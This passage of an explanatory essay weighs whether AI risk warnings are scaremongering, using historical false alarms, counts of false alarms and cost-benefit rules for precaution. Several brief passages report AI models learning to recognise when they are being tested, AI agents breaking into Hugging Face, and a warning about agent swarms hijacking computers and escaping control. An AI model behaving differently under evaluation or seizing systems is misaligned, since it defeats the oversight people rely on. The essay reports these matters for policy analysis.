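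| Genetic engineering: altered organisms could spread disease or damage nature | Unproven fears block useful work | Campaign groups, in the case of Golden Rice | Researchers and crop developers | Biologists paused for seven months; a court blocked Golden Rice | No special danger appeared; children went without the rice |
| Year-2000 bug: computers would fail | Consultants were selling fear | Consultants and software suppliers | Organisations that would have to pay | Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs | Little failed; people dispute how much the repairs prevented |

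Knowing who stood to gain would not have shown anyone which warnings were true. The makers of leaded petrol and the developers of Golden Rice both had reason to dismiss warnings about their products. The warnings about leaded petrol were true, while little evidence has so far supported those about Golden Rice.

### Demands for proof and control of the evidence

In several disputes, the people who demanded proof also controlled the research that might have supplied it. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s. NASA expected engineers to produce data before it would stop a launch, but it had neglected the analysis that might have provided some of that data. AI developers now hold much of the evidence about their own models, and Anthropic decided how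 much of METR's evidence other people could read.

Evidence can also be missing because few people have looked for it. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades the European Union spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3 per cent went to studying possible hazards. Between 1992 and 2002 the US Department of Agriculture spent about 1 per cent of its biotechnology research money on risks. Some American academics had trouble studying genetically modified seeds because companies owned the seeds, and 26 of these academics signed a letter of complaint.

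The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) gives the example of BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists identified in 1986. British officials treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually found that they did.

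Other disputes went better because outsiders could investigate. Independent scientists tested the warning about CFCs, and any organisation could test its own computers by setting their clocks forward to 2000. So when someone demands proof of a danger, it helps to ask who could find that proof and whether they are looking.

Fear of public alarm appears in fewer of the cases. It was a reason for secrecy at the Atomic Energy Commission and, if the Apollo story is true, at NASA. The AI companies, by contrast, have published some alarming findings about their own models, and Anthropic gave reasons other than public panic for what it withheld.

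It would be a mistake to heed every warning, because caution about nuclear power and Golden Rice probably led to deaths. We would miss this if we looked only at leaded petrol and Challenger, where people should have heeded the warnings. To know which pair is more typical, we would need to know how often warnings are false.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), looked for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They were updating an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from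 a few publications, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it. A ban, a restriction or a compulsory label counted, but a decision to do more research did not.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the scale they used, which comes from climate science, this means at least 67 per cent.

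For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and finally for journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example | Why they put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours | Scientists lack high confidence that there is no harm |
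| Unregulated alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator acted on the alarm |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics considered only some of the dangers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Reducing one danger could increase another |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin | The case met both conditions |

The American swine flu programme was the most harmful of the four false alarms. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The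 syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government stopped the programme.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee hardly discussed this, and its leaders thought distributing the vaccine after such a sign would take too long.

The other three false alarms did less damage. In 1977 the United States required a warning label for the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of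 Agriculture expected a disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the maize crop, so it decided that farmers should plant extra. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

None of these was scaremongering, because officials had reasonable evidence for their fears. Hansen and Tickner argue that in most of the four cases nobody could have known at the time that the danger was not real. They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking precautions.

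### How far to trust the review

The two conditions exclude some alarms that most people would call false. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated while the alarm lasted. For those parents it was a false alarm, even though no regulator acted on it. The Scientific Alliance, which opposes much environmental regulation, makes this objection in a commentary published by Cambridge Network. It also objects that the review left genetically modified crops unresolved, which is fair as far as human health is concerned, since the reviews cited by Wesseler and Zilberman found no support for claims of harm.

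The conditions also don't cover exaggeration, which is central to the scaremongering charge. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. But most forests were not known to have been harmed, so anyone who warned that acid rain was killing forests everywhere would have been exaggerating the risk.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the review, Cox (2007) argues that its criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real. For example, regulators often make deliberately cautious assumptions about how dangerous a substance is, and he says the researchers treated some of these as measurements. He also says they treated some statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. The review therefore requires strong evidence that a risk is absent but sometimes accepts weak evidence that it is present.

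The share of false alarms depends heavily on the unresolved cases. Without the three categories that concern other questions, 64 cases remain: 28 real risks, 4 false alarms and 32 that scientists had not settled. False alarms would make up 6 per cent of these if all 32 turned out to be real risks, and 56 per cent if all turned out to be false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner also favour precaution, and their chapter appears in a collection that argues for more of it. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they list all 88 so anyone can try. But they go beyond their evidence when they say false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, because they did not count missed hazards the same way.

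The figure of 4 in 88 covers only contested cases, leaving out warnings that everyone now accepts and alarms that everyone has forgotten, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be false. It does count against the critics who compiled the lists. They presumably chose what they thought were good examples of needless regulation, yet at least 28 of the 88 cases seem to have involved some real danger.

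### Two other counts

Other researchers have counted false alarms and reached very different results.

| Count | Cases | How the researchers chose them | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 | Regulations that somebody had called needless | 4 (5 per cent) |
| Mazur | 31 | Public controversies over technology, 1948–1971 | 13 (42 per cent) |
| Green | 26 | Alarms that seemed similar to the one over global warming | 26 (100 per cent) |

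The sociologist Allan Mazur took his cases from a list that an earlier researcher had compiled in the 1970s, so he did not choose them to suit his conclusion. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true if they did not appear amid a wave of other alarms.

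Mazur found that warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were no more or less likely to be true than others. This counts against people who dismiss a warning because of its dramatic delivery, as well as campaigners who think heavy news coverage shows they are right. His other findings give a mixed picture of the warnings about AI. METR's investigations resemble ordinary research, but Coxon's resignation and the extinction statement do not, and all of them appeared amid many other alarms about AI. With only 31 cases, these patterns are a rough guide at best.

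Green (2011), in the unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm*, concluded that all 26 past alarms studied were false and that the alarm over global warming would be too. The statistician Gelman (2013), in a blog post titled *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two cases he knew about in Green and Scott Armstrong's account of the same project. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast of harm as wrong in direction, as if radon saved lives, although most experts think it causes lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner classed both radon and global warming as real risks. Counts of false alarms can range from almost none of the cases to all of them because analysts choose different cases and disagree about how to classify them.

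### Critics of precaution

Some critics would object to precautions even if false alarms were rare. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argues that societies become safer by taking risks and learning from their errors. He accepts that they should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but thinks it is usually better to get good at recovering from harm. For example, according to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers, banning a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for years may lead them to replace it with one that nobody understands.

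Wildavsky held to this view after Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated four days after the accident, he wrote that it had not refuted the idea that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He argued that risks were unlikely to have grown so quickly in so many parts of life at once, so people's new fears were probably due more to changes in the people than to changes in the world.

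Learning from error works well when somebody notices the error and people can recover from it. The Apollo 1 fire led engineers to build a safer capsule. Leaded petrol was also a case of trial and error, but for decades hardly anyone independent was looking for the error, and children who had already absorbed the lead could not undo the harm.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objects instead that a strong version of the principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. This version would require regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from bad medicines but delays good ones. Sunstein argues that people think the strong principle gives them guidance only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

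Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, and cites cases where governments responded too slowly to real dangers. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation.

His position is closer to Hansen and Tickner's than it may seem. Their example of nitrites shows how regulators can deal with both the risk of using a substance and the risk of going without it. Nitrites protect cured meat against botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators kept nitrites legal but required producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful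 reaction. Within about a year nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing substances and was still protected against botulism.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Sunstein points out that people tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. Scholars can make the same mistake with case studies. Many used prominent disputes, such as that over genetically modified food, to argue that Europe was more cautious than the United States. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) call drawing conclusions from cases chosen "by convenience or prominence" an "invitation to bias and error".

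They tried to avoid this by collecting 403 lists of risks from 252 publications. Merging duplicates and removing unsuitable entries left 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each one from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, although Europe may have become slightly more cautious after about 1990.

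Researchers could study warnings in the same way, by listing old ones without regard to outcome and checking how a random sample turned out. The work would be slow, since compiling the list of risks alone took Hammitt and colleagues about a year, with a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants. Their list was also imperfect, because most of it came from academic studies of how people perceive risk.

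The eight disputes in the table were chosen because they are well documented, which makes them the kind of sample that Hammitt and colleagues warn against. Challenger led to a presidential commission because seven people died. Nobody appoints a commission to study a warning that engineers quietly acted on or one that was forgotten within a month. The European Environment Agency's two collections have a similar bias, since only 5 of their 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

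### How AI differs from the older cases

AI changes much faster than petrol or reactors did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the result an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm. Fast change therefore supports sceptics who oppose detailed, permanent rules, but it also supports those who warn of AI risks when they ask for research and monitoring to start now. A forty-year gap in independent research, like the one on leaded petrol, would be much more dangerous with AI.

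AI is also harder to control than most older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, notes that AI is software rather than a physical material and that private companies dominate it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Wildavsky's approach of correcting errors as they appear is more suitable when a model runs on a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so there is a stronger case for caution before release.

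Tests of AI models are also less reassuring than tests of valves or computer clocks were, because models are learning to recognise when they are being tested, as Fattahi (2026) notes in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This strengthens the case for warning about AI risks, but it doesn't support any particular forecast of disaster.

Some of the people building AI warn that it might kill everyone, which the makers of leaded petrol never said of their product. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build such systems, quotes Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent and Altman as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Such statements add credibility to the warnings, but less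 than they would if fear could not also attract investors. The closest precedent is the 1974 letter from biologists who were sincere and well informed but probably wrong about the danger.

Experts disagree about AI far more than they did about most of the older dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Hinton puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio at 20 per cent, while LeCun puts it below 0.01 per cent. Published estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power.

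Surveys don't remove the disagreement. The survey of AI researchers with the 5 per cent median had a mean of 16.2 per cent, because some researchers gave much higher figures. Results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among people attending a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a slightly different question before it began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the researchers' question to 241 AI models, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

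Experts also lack a record of accurate forecasts about very advanced AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. It cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81 per cent, and another quarter at only 30 per cent. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. One result can't show that an estimate of 30 per cent was wrong. It is a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will progress slowly, but it isn't evidence about whether more capable AI would kill anyone.

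The disagreement among experts weakens confident claims on both sides. Most experts do not expect AI to cause human extinction, but experts as a group have not dismissed the possibility.

Finally, the worst outcome predicted for AI, human extinction, has no precedent, which helps the sceptics. Critics of leaded petrol, by contrast, could point to centuries of poisoned painters and printers. But the lack of a precedent is weak evidence of safety, since anyone alive to check will find that humanity has survived so far. Molina and Rowland also warned of damage that nobody had yet seen, but other scientists could test each step of their explanation. As Marcus complains, the predictions of extinction have not come with an explanation that can be tested in this way.

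## How analysts weigh a false alarm against a missed hazard

People often have to respond to a warning before experts agree on whether the danger is real. Risk analysts therefore ask how likely the danger would have to be for a precaution to be worth its downsides. This calculation is the basis for their standard reply to the charge of scaremongering, which is that a warning can be worth acting on even if no disaster follows.

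### The basic rule

Suppose a regulator is considering a safety measure for a new technology. The measure costs *C*. If the danger is real, the public will lose *L* without the measure, and the measure would prevent a fraction *e* of that loss. The probability that the danger is real is *p*.

1. Without the measure, the expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is *p* × *L*.
2. With the measure, the public pays *C* for certain and still suffers whatever harm the measure fails to prevent. The expected total is *C* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *L*.
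3. The measure lowers the total if *C* is less than *e* × *p* × *L*. It is therefore worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

If the measure costs £10 million and would prevent half of a £1,000 million loss, the threshold is 10 divided by 500, or 2 per cent. Of 50 warnings that each have a 2 per cent chance of being true, on average one will be true and 49 will be false alarms. Acting on all 50 costs £500 million, which is what the measure saves in the one real case. The public therefore breaks even with 49 false alarms for every true warning, and gains if there are fewer.

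*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to the boy costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real wolf costs $600. Assuming the villagers can save all the sheep, the boy should call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

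### Counting what a delay costs

If the safety measure also keeps the technology off the market for a year, and the public loses £390 million of benefits, the full cost is £400 million and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. The regulator can then accept at most one false alarm for every four true ones. If the cost passed £500 million, which is the most harm the measure can prevent, it would not be worth taking even if the danger were certain.

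The objection about lost development matters because a regulator who counted only the £10 million would impose the measure at a probability of 2 per cent, even though it would benefit the public only if the probability was above 80 per cent. This mistake is easy to make because, as Sunstein points out, people dislike losses much more than they like gains of the same size, so they tend to focus on the harm a technology might do and disregard the benefits they would miss.

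The critics still have to show that a particular measure would cause the delay. Letting outside evaluators into an AI company disrupts its work far less than a year-long pause would. So someone could support outside evaluation and oppose the pause without changing their estimate of the danger.

### Testing before deciding

A regulator can sometimes pay for a test before choosing. The test is worth something only if its result could change the decision. In the table, the test always gives the right answer, and the other figures are the same as in the example.

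| Cost of the measure | Chance the danger is real | Best choice without a test | Expected total without a test | Expected total with a test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 10 per cent | Take the measure | £60 million | £51 million | £9 million |
| £400 million | 10 per cent | Do nothing | £100 million | £90 million | £10 million |
| £400 million | 80 per cent | Either | £800 million | £720 million | £80 million |

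When the measure costs £400 million and the chance of danger is 80 per cent, the regulator expects to lose £800 million whether or not it adopts the measure. With a test, it would pay for the measure only if the danger was real. In that case it would lose £900 million, the £400 million cost plus £500 million of remaining harm. There is an 80 per cent chance of this, so the expected loss with a test is £720 million.

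Testing is most valuable when the measure is expensive and the probability is close to the threshold. If the measure costs only £10 million, the regulator might as well take it at once, because a long study could cost more than it saved.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one never raises a false alarm but detects a real danger only half the time. With the £400 million measure and an 80 per cent chance of danger, the test would be worth £40 million instead of £80 million. After a reassuring result, the chance of danger would still be about 67 per cent.

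Tests of AI models can miss hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and in use. It cites a study of models trained to sound warm. Their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of other models, and their errors included unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

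### Harm that people can undo

Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on whether people could undo the harm from going ahead without it. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A year's study would settle the question, but keeping the technology off the market for that year would cost £40 million.

If the harm is irreversible, releasing the technology now risks £1,000 million. The expected loss is £100 million, so it is better to wait. But if regulators could withdraw the technology after a year, with only £100 million of harm done, the expected loss is £10 million, and it is better to release the technology and watch it closely. Waiting makes sense when the probability of harm is above 4 per cent if the harm is irreversible, but only when it is above 40 per cent if regulators can withdraw the technology after a year.

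Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while people gather information. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) explains that a harm may be treated as irreversible because it removes choices that people would want later or because it destroys something unique. Human extinction would do both. Publishing a model's weights removes the choice of withdrawing the model, although people might still repair the damage it does.

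He also notes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards. The death of a patient waiting for a delayed medicine is irreversible too, so irreversibility doesn't always favour delay.

### Probabilities that nobody can agree on

The rule requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. Analysts can still work out the threshold and then ask whether the probability is likely to exceed it. This is often easier than estimating the probability itself, and it shows which disagreements affect the decision. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and Yann LeCun's of less than 0.01 per cent fall on opposite sides of a 2 per cent threshold, so the decision depends on which is closer to the truth. With an 80 per cent threshold, neither estimate would justify the measure.

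The basic rule also minimises the average loss, which suits someone who faces many small risks and can survive bad luck. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compares this with trying to avoid the worst losses. In his example, a hazard such as frost occurs on one day in 30, and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The forecaster keeps average losses lowest by accepting false alarms on about 8 per cent of the safe days, and would then catch just under half of the frosts. Limiting losses in an unusually bad month requires accepting false alarms on 23 per cent of the safe days, and the forecaster would then catch about three-quarters of the frosts.

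Fear of a ruinous loss can therefore justify more false alarms than the basic rule allows. But another of Stephenson's results helps sceptics. Forecasts are usually less accurate for rarer events. For extremely rare events, acting on warnings is better on average than doing nothing only if forecasters warn much less often than the events occur.

### Losses that swamp everything else

When the possible loss is enormous, the probability needed to justify a precaution can become absurdly low. Suppose that delaying AI would cause a million deaths but reduce the expected loss from extinction by one-hundredth. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 1.25 per cent. If an analyst also counts a thousand times as many people who might live in future, the threshold drops to about 1 in 80,000. With a large enough future population,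 almost any delay would be justified by an extinction scenario, however improbable.

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. AI might prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, so delaying it could increase the risk of extinction. A delay might also let less careful developers take the lead, in which case *e* would be negative. When the stakes are this high, whether a precaution reduces the danger at all matters more than what people give up for it.

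Sunstein solves only part of the problem. He thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though the expected toll is one death. He also thinks a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance makes no sense, "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic". That exception leaves the problem unsolved for extinction. He adds that a possible risk needs some scientific plausibility before anyone regulates it, which rules out invented disasters. As Price argued in reply to *Nature*, experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, so the case for precautions doesn't have to rest on minute probabilities.

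### Credibility lost through false alarms

The basic rule assumes that people keep responding however many alarms turn out to be false. Roulston and Smith examine what happens if they don't. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. If the forecaster warns at a 30 per cent probability, only 30 per cent respond, because the many false alarms have led the rest to ignore warnings.

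When protection is very cheap, the best threshold in this model is about 58 per cent instead of almost zero. On the same assumptions, the boy in the fable should be about 59 per cent sure there is a wolf before he raises the alarm. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for its early warnings of severe weather.

They chose this relationship to keep the mathematics manageable, and describe people's real response to false alarms as "poorly understood". The benefit of warning less often may also be small. When they modelled rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, choosing the best warning threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5 per cent, because few forecasts were confident enough to get a response.

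Analysts prefer forecasters to state the probability. A forecaster who says only that a storm is coming has made assumptions about what protection costs and how many false alarms people will tolerate. If the forecaster says there is a 20 per cent chance, a farmer and a school can each decide what to do. The forecaster also has no reason to adjust the estimate to protect a reputation. By this standard, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone is more useful than a statement that it could. But weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, and nobody can check estimates of extinction that way.

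### The European Commission's tests

Governments also use tests that don't require a precise probability. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out six for any precaution that officials take under scientific uncertainty. The measure should:

1. be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen;
2. treat comparable situations alike;
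3. be consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete;
4. take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
5. be open to review as new evidence arrives;
6. allow officials to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission calls a measure proportionate if it fits the chosen level of protection, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. It regards the choice of that level as political. It has a separate test for costs because a measure could be proportionate and still cost too much. The Commission says a total ban may be excessive for some risks and the only possible response to others.

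The requirement to treat comparable situations alike matters for AI because rules can favour one company over another. The European Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. David Sacks raised a similar concern when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models is also about unequal treatment.

The Commission would keep a precaution in place while the evidence remains incomplete and the risk still seems too high. This stops governments from lifting a ban merely because a deadline has passed, but the ban could last indefinitely if nobody does the research. The test of who is responsible for producing the evidence reduces that danger. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's online legal service, officials decide case by case whether a producer must show that a product is safe.

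Sunstein calls the Commission's guidelines "generally quite sensible", but he objects to the principle that health takes precedence over economic considerations, because a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous cost. Very large spending can also harm health by leaving people with less money for other things.

### Why strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein objects that strong precaution rules out every choice. His objection applies to the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), under which an activity "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand its possible harms.

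One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 officials were considering cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. A strong precautionary principle would require the stricter limit because arsenic might kill people, but would also forbid it because spending so much money might kill people too.

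An analyst would instead divide the cost by the number of lives saved. At $200 million, that comes to between about $1.8 million and $40 million per life. This might be a bargain at the low end but not at the high end, depending on what else the money could do, so better evidence about arsenic would be valuable.

Applied to AI, a strong principle would likewise forbid both releasing a powerful model that might cause a disaster and withholding one that might save lives. The basic rule avoids this problem because it counts the harm on both sides.

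### When the evidence may come too late

All of these methods work better if somebody can gather the evidence in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long for better. It arises partly because the best AI models improve from month to month while major laws usually take years. Developers also keep much of what they know private, and outsiders can't easily repeat their work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that spends longer on tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

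Early rules can become outdated. For example, computing thresholds like the one in SB 53 count only the computing power used to train a model, but developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question.

Assessments also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. The attack on Hugging Face did not disprove this, but by then their evidence was at least seven months old. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned, in its *Preliminary Report* for the United Nations, that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

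One response is an "if-then" commitment, in which a developer decides in advance which test results will trigger which precautions. This saves time and makes it harder to move the threshold once a product is ready to sell. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks contain such commitments. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safeguards cost much less than withholding a model, so a lower probability of harm was enough to justify them.

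These commitments are mostly voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well such practices work. A company can also drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its commitment to slow down or stop.

Governments can also require developers to disclose more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points AI researchers agree on, recommends more transparency and a reporting system that produces evidence about risks. Like tests, such reports would be most useful when the choice is close and the precaution is expensive.

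### Stating a danger without causing panic or fatalism

People who panic about a danger respond to how bad it would be and ignore how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people facing a possible electric shock or financial penalty thought mainly about the outcome, not its probability. A warning that describes only the catastrophe invites the same reaction.

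But people can also underreact to unlikely disasters. Roulston and Smith cite insurance research in which people were unwilling to protect themselves against improbable but potentially catastrophic events. A frightening message may therefore alarm one listener and leave another unmoved. Stating a probability lets both check their reactions against it.

The evidence suggests that warnings about AI cause mild concern more than panic. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a single reading of headlines about extinction frightened people only a little.

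Fatalists make a different mistake. They assume that *e* is zero, so no precaution is worth taking however likely the danger. Pinker fears that people who expect doom will respond this way and stop trying to solve problems. Fatalism may help explain why Trippenbach and colleagues found that talk of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, but people may also have thought extinction unlikely or too remote to worry about.

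Someone warning of a risk can address both mistakes by estimating what will happen if developers carry on as they are and what will happen if they take a particular precaution. The difference between the two estimates shows what the precaution would achieve. Giving two estimates would also meet Amodei's objection to a single fixed probability.

### Five questions to ask about an AI warning

An analyst can ask the same questions about any AI warning. Amodei's September 2026 warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet is a useful example because he was unusually specific.

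1. How would the harm happen? Amodei described agents hijacking vast numbers of computers. Agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so researchers can study the early steps.
2. How likely is it? The answer should include a range and say what it assumes people will do. "Might" could mean 1 per cent or 60 per cent, and a precaution may be worth taking at one and not at the other.
3. When could it happen? Amodei said within six to twelve months. A date tells a government whether it has time to run tests first.
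4. What would show that the warning was wrong? Amodei's forecast runs out in September 2027. If companies have added safeguards by then, analysts will need evidence from near misses and from less careful companies as well as the absence of an attack.
5. What would the proposed measure cost, and how much of the danger would it remove? Giving evaluators more access is cheap, so even a small chance of disaster could justify it. Slowing development for a year or two could delay medicines and other benefits, so it needs a higher probability or a larger reduction in the danger. Anyone who proposes to do nothing should also estimate the harm they are prepared to risk.
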